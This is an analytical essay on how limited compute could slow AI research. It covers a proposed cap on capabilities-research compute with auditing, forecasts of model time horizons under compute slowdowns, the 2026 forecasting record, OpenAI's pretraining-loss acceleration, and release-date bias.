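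By Greenblatt's formula, cutting experiment compute from 66 units to 20 would slow research by about 42% if labour stayed the same. But the cut would also apply to coding agents that work on capabilities. If agents did nearly all the research, labour would shrink along with experiments, and research would slow by about 70%. The same cut would therefore slow research more as labs automate, at least while a lab can't buy more chips. Training runs would have to shrink too, which would slow progress further.

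Limiting capabilities research to a fixed percentage of a lab's compute would not slow it for long. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. A lab whose fleet grew that fast would have 66 units for capabilities research again after a year, even at 20% of the total. The extra customers would also bring in money for more chips. To keep research slow, the lab would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit research to an absolute amount of compute.

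The policy would cost labs less than a shutdown because chips that serve customers earn revenue, and subscribers would probably get higher usage limits. The policy also covers all capabilities research, so a lab couldn't move the chips to other models, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra.

### Checking where the chips went

Dean and Larsen want each company to log every workload with its owner, the type and number of chip-hours, and the code, data or model involved, so that the policy can be verified. The log would also link each agent to the jobs it started. Without those links, a lab could record an agent as office software even if the agent launched hundreds of training experiments.

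The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to sort the work into categories. Anything that improves capabilities would count as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. Customer conversations that the company later trains on would have their own category, because they contribute to both revenue and the next model. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classified as capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the result.

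Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because labs would then have a strong reason to cheat. A lab might run work on chips missing from its records or describe capabilities research as safety research. They recommend publishing the figures first under California's frontier AI law, and later in financial disclosures or under other rules with serious penalties for false statements. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error around 6% even if a company tried to evade the rules.

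If that means 6% of the whole fleet, a lab with a 20% limit could actually be using 26%, which is 30% more than it had agreed to. Research would then go between 13% and 30% faster than it would at the limit, depending on how much of the labour agents supplied. An error of that size would weaken a slowdown but not make it pointless.

Getting labs to accept the audit in the first place would be harder. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion about it.

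## How do forecasts of AI progress take scarce compute into account?

A forecaster who expects a lab to run short of chips has to turn the missing chips into missing months. The simplest way is to generalize the calculation of how far Chinese labs lag behind American ones. If compute normally grows g-fold a year and the lab has only 1/f of what it planned, then:

delay in years = ln f ÷ ln g

Having half the planned compute delays a lab by six months if compute grows fourfold a year, and by nine months if it grows 2.5-fold a year. The table gives the delays in months.

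| Compute the lab has | Growth of 2.5× a year | Growth of 3.3× | Growth of 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of plan | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Half of plan | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| A fifth of plan | 21 | 16 | 14 |

This formula is for a one-time shortfall, after which growth returns to its old rate and the delay stays the same. If growth itself falls from g-fold to h-fold a year, a level of compute that the lab planned to reach in T years arrives late by:

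delay in years = T × (ln g ÷ ln h − 1)

If compute growth falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, a target one year away slips by six months and a target four years away slips by two years. Losing half the compute once would also delay the one-year target by six months, so it is hard to tell from early delays which kind of shortage a lab has.

Both formulas give the date when the lab has the chips, which isn't quite the date when it has the model, because better methods also reduce the compute a given model needs. If they reduce it 3.5-fold a year and the shortage doesn't affect research, having half the compute delays the model by only about three months. If the lab also has to cut experiments, its methods improve more slowly, and the delay moves back towards six months.

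### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

The most explicit forecast of this kind uses time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. On METR's software tasks it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to that trend if compute stopped growing so fast. They started from two equations:

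time horizon = F(algorithms × training compute)

yearly improvement in algorithms ∝ algorithms^(1−β) × (experiment compute)^λ

F can be almost any smooth function. In the second equation, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by "algorithms" gives the growth rate of algorithms, which rises with experiment compute and falls as algorithms improve. Growth therefore slows when algorithms get ahead of experiments and speeds up when they fall behind, until it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. Whitfill and his coauthors estimate that half of this adjustment takes only months, because compute has been growing so quickly.

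They also assume that training and experiments keep roughly constant shares of R&D compute. Everything that drives the time horizon then grows in step with one quantity:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates for years, which implies that γ was steady too. If it stays that way, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. (Growth is logarithmic here, so half of fourfold growth is twofold growth.)

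As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of downloadable models whose developers trained several sizes with the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks. It explained 95% when they replaced each model's training compute with the least compute that could have trained an equally good model, using the best balance of model size and data. The slope, γ, was about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplied the time horizon by 2.8. They tested only two families and inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The line also flattened a little at the top.

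The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information, which imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. This slowdown delays the first model with a 50% chance of finishing a one-month task from 2029, on the old trend, to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen in the slow years, as in the second formula above. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays are longer, and even a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

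These large delays depend on leaving researchers out of the second equation, in which only experiment compute improves algorithms. That assumption rules out a self-sustaining loop in which AI researchers keep improving AI on a fixed stock of chips, and the paper says its forecast holds only until such a loop begins.

When an appendix adds human researchers to the calculation, the result changes only slightly, and halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by 45% instead of 50%. This assumes that research labour grows 1.6-fold a year, like OpenAI's headcount, but AI agents can add labour much faster than hiring can. With the appendix's numbers, labour growing about 6.7-fold a year would fully offset a drop in compute growth from fourfold to twofold. AI would have to multiply each researcher's output by about 4.2 every year on top of normal hiring. The tenfold gain that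 Cotra infers for Anthropic would cover about 19 months of that, after which AI would have to raise output further.

Some improvements may also come from better data rather than from experiments on algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and data. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Preparing data also takes compute, particularly when a model writes it, but it is less clear that a lab with half the chips would collect and filter text half as well. Patel and Han's training runs were tiny by frontier standards, so the study may have missed improvements that appear only in large models.

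### Measured time horizons since the forecast

Time horizons have so far grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend that Whitfill and his coauthors expected to slow down. The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. From o1 to GPT-5, the estimate grew 4.5-fold in eight months, a doubling time of under four months. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at more than ten hours, though with a very wide margin of error. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5 would have given about five and a half hours.

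This casts some doubt on the idea that time horizons grow in fixed proportion to compute, though it can't refute the projected slowdown, which doesn't start until about 2028. If time horizons double every seven months when compute grows fourfold a year, the pace between o1 and GPT-5 would have required compute to grow about 14-fold a year, but OpenAI's computing power only roughly quadrupled in 2025. However, two models are a small sample, and labs were expanding reinforcement learning quickly at the time, which may have given a one-time boost.

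METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend in time horizons "somewhat", and that more investment in algorithms would partly offset this. It also predicted that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, so AI would be able to complete one-month tasks sooner. If so, the paper on compute slowdowns omits research labour from its forecast for the period when that labour starts to matter most.

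Newer measurements may not settle this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. To estimate a time horizon, METR needs tasks long enough that the best models fail some of them, and an estimate of how long people would take. Getting both is slow and expensive when the tasks last weeks.

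### Compute in AI 2027 and its successor

Other forecasts include automated researchers from the start. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four coauthors, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that divides its compute among training models, generating training data, running experiments, serving customers and running automated researchers. As its models improve, OpenBrain shifts compute from customers and pretraining to data generation and automated research.

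In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain can run plenty of AI researchers but is short of compute for their experiments. At one stage it runs 200,000 copies of a model, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30-fold. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. Later, 300,000 copies of a better model think at 50 times human speed, and progress speeds up about 50-fold. AI 2027 says that a workforce of that size would achieve more if it had more compute for experiments. Scarce compute therefore makes the labour much less productive, but there is so much labour that progress still becomes extremely fast.

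The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a more formal model in December 2025. It separately forecasts training compute, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI coders, and projects that all three will grow more slowly later on. In the model, coders and experiment compute combine to produce experiments. The value of those experiments also depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing what to test and learning from the result.

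Suppose a lab has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month but only enough coders to set up 50. Doubling the number of coders would double its research, but doubling it again would add nothing, because all the chips would already be in use. (In the real model, the limit is gradual rather than sudden.) Better research taste would still help, since the lab might learn twice as much from the same 100 experiments. When compute is tight in this model, automating coding speeds up research only to a limited extent, and the forecast depends much more on how quickly AI learns to choose good experiments.

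Slower growth in compute also holds back AI research in three ways. It delays the training of models that could do the research, leaves fewer chips to run them on, and limits the experiments they can try. Few other forecasts represent all of these effects. The drawback is that research taste, the most important quantity when chips are scarce, is one of the most uncertain because nobody has measured it well.

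### When the labs run out of other people's chips

These models take the future supply of compute as given. Epoch AI gives a reason to expect the leading labs' compute to grow more slowly. It has been growing faster than the world's stock of chips because the labs have taken a larger share of that stock, and their share can't exceed 100%. In Epoch's illustration, two labs reach about 80% of the world's compute within five years, assuming the world's stock triples annually. If the stock grows only 2.6-fold a year, the most recent one-year estimate, and the labs' growth is unchanged, they reach that share in a little over three years, by early 2029.

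After that, the labs can grow only about as fast as the world's supply. If their compute grows 2.6-fold a year instead of fourfold, each year of planned growth takes about 17 months. If time horizons follow compute, their doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about ten. The labs could reach this limit sooner than in the two-lab example, because Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also want more chips. The five labs together may already have close to half of the world's working compute.

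OpenAI's plans already imply somewhat slower growth in compute. The company expects its data centres to draw a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, compared with threefold a year in 2024 and 2025. With improvements in chips included, its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year instead of fourfold.

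The labs' orders complicate the argument because they encourage manufacturers to build more factories, so supply might grow faster than it does now. Epoch AI also doesn't predict that progress will stop in 2029. The stock of compute keeps growing even if sales level off. After a year of 2.6-fold growth, buying the same amount again the next year would increase the stock by 62%, and by 38% the year after. The labs would still have far more compute than today and could keep improving their methods.

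### How forecasters did in 2026

Forecasters who expected slower progress did badly in 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

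| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
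| Largest AI company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Even *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme, underestimated revenue. According to an assessment Todd cites, events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the old one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A jump from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can quickly become a high one.

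Neither mistake had much to do with compute, since the labs got roughly the compute growth they wanted in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple what it spent in 2025. Someone who had predicted exactly how many chips the labs would have could still have missed the FrontierMath result by a wide margin, because the surprise was how much capability the labs got from each chip. The record therefore isn't a fair test of forecasts that expect compute to run short in 2028 or 2029. It does show that progress per unit of compute, which those forecasts also depend on, can change a great deal in a year.

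### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, began falling much faster at OpenAI in 2026. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that labs use them to set common safety limits. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, 2026), covers 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 and tested on a private sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

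Standard scaling laws predict the opposite. They have roughly this form:

loss = floor + k ÷ (effective training compute)^a

Each tenfold increase in effective compute, meaning chips and better methods combined, removes the same fraction of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor. As this gap shrinks, the loss should fall more and more slowly if effective compute grows at a steady rate. A sevenfold speed-up in that fall means that OpenAI's pretraining suddenly got much more compute, much better methods, or both.

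OpenAI may also have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the chart mostly fits what outsiders already knew. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Brockman described Spud, the model for which OpenAI had closed its video app Sora, as two years of research coming together, and Spud dates from about when the line on the chart bends. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied a backlog of ideas all at once, and then used compute that it could have used earlier. A lab can catch up this way only once. Altman's admission of missteps in pretraining research supports this explanation.

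Scarce compute may also help explain why the line was flatter before 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that pretraining had improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that GPT-4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5. So OpenAI had a model in February 2025 that predicted its code about as well as one it released in 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, an expensive model, while "out of GPUs", and then used less compute for GPT-5's final run. It may have accepted a worse loss because it lacked the compute to serve models as large as GPT-4.5 to everyone. If so, newer chips helped the line to fall later.

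The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that part of the bend could be measurement error. OpenAI says that its test sample is small, and it changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the score. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement error explains the bend, and the token change came too early to cause a break in 2026. The researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calls the disclosure rare and takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining hasn't reached a plateau, which is a safer conclusion than the exact ratio of seven.

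Even a real sevenfold change in loss wouldn't mean that AI as a whole was improving seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because of o3's reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), makes the same objection to using loss as a limit and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki.

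The capability indices also show no matching break for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model could then be much better at prediction but gain less from long reasoning than earlier models did. If the hypothesis is right, some of the improvement in pretraining may not have reached OpenAI's products yet.

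### Cotra's reading, and why compute may still bind

METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and Cotra thinks this evidence points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team, expected. If AI is already speeding up research this much, the better models that result will speed it up further. A naive extrapolation of this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra presents this as an implication of the trend, not a settled prediction.

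She also says that as the easy ideas run out, AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. Scarce compute also means that each further speed-up takes more labour. With her equal weights for labour and experiment compute, and a third of progress coming from larger training runs, doubling the overall pace of progress takes about six times the labour, even before allowing for harder ideas. Doubling it again takes about 30 times the original labour.

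Scarce compute could still slow AI progress, even though progress was fast in 2026. The labs' compute was growing three- or fourfold at the time, so that year isn't evidence of what would happen without such growth. Some of the acceleration may also come from steps that a lab can take only once. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, notes that OpenAI's capability trend doubled in slope in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but that neither lab sped up twice. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, a year or so after OpenAI did. Reinforcement learning can grow very fast while it uses a small part of a lab's compute, but once it uses a large part, it can grow only as fast as the lab's total compute.

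Epoch AI found something similar when it tested four measures of capability. Three accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, didn't accelerate. Models got only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and labs hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks. This pattern fits a boost from one new training method better than generally faster research, which should have sped up progress on WeirdML too. But the timing can't rule out that AI-driven research has since become the cause at Anthropic, which is what METR concluded.

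The gains from better training methods may depend on more compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If many real improvements are like that, a lab whose training runs stop growing will also see its methods improve more slowly. Davidson agrees that this counts against an explosion of progress on fixed hardware but thinks the effect is small. His reason is that labs probably measure their efficiency gains every few months, at close to the current scale, so little of the measured gain can come from growth in scale since the last measurement. He asks labs to publish the data that would settle the question.

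In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd treats rising compute prices as a possible sign of faster AI progress. Better algorithms let each chip do more valuable work, so labs will pay more for it. A 30% rise in rental prices could therefore mean that a shortage is holding research back or that research is going unusually well.

For the next year, fast progress looks more likely than a slowdown caused by compute. METR saw no clear bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms over that period, although Globaia notes that METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. The argument for a slowdown is stronger for 2028 and later, when the labs may have few other users left to outbid for compute. By then AI may have replaced much of the human labour in research. Whether that makes up for slower growth in chips depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments,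 which nobody has measured reliably.

### Release dates as a measure of progress

Most of these trends are plotted by public release date, which can be months after the lab began using the model. A constant gap shifts every point by the same amount and leaves the forecast growth rate unchanged, but a changing gap distorts it. If labs hold models back for two months at the start of a year and eight months at the end, the public sees only six months of progress in that year, and AI progress seems to have slowed by half. If the gap instead shrinks from eight months to two, the public sees 18 months of progress in a year.

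METR's chart of loss for OpenAI's models may understate how fast loss fell. METR plotted the models by release date and left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fitted line, although it had lower loss than anything on sale. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, shares its pretraining with the model that OpenAI used for a well-known mathematical result in September. If that is right, the pretraining was finished at least two months before the chart suggests. Loss would then have fallen to that model's level within about seven months of the February break, not nine. That makes the fall nearly 30% steeper than it looks, provided the break is dated correctly.

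The bias is sometimes smaller. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), also on LessWrong, redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's models. Two of the unnamed internal models had the same dates as public ones and differed from them by less than two points on the capability index, or about three weeks of progress at the current trend. But each pair is probably two versions of the same model, so these comparisons don't show how far ahead the next generation was.

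Scarce compute can widen the gap between a lab's internal and public models, because a lab that can't yet serve a new model to customers can still use it for research. A forecaster who sees only public models would wrongly conclude that the shortage had slowed research. The error is worst when a lab moves chips from serving customers to running experiments, because public progress then stalls while internal progress speeds up. Labs could remove most of this bias by publishing the dates when each model finished pretraining and when staff began using it.
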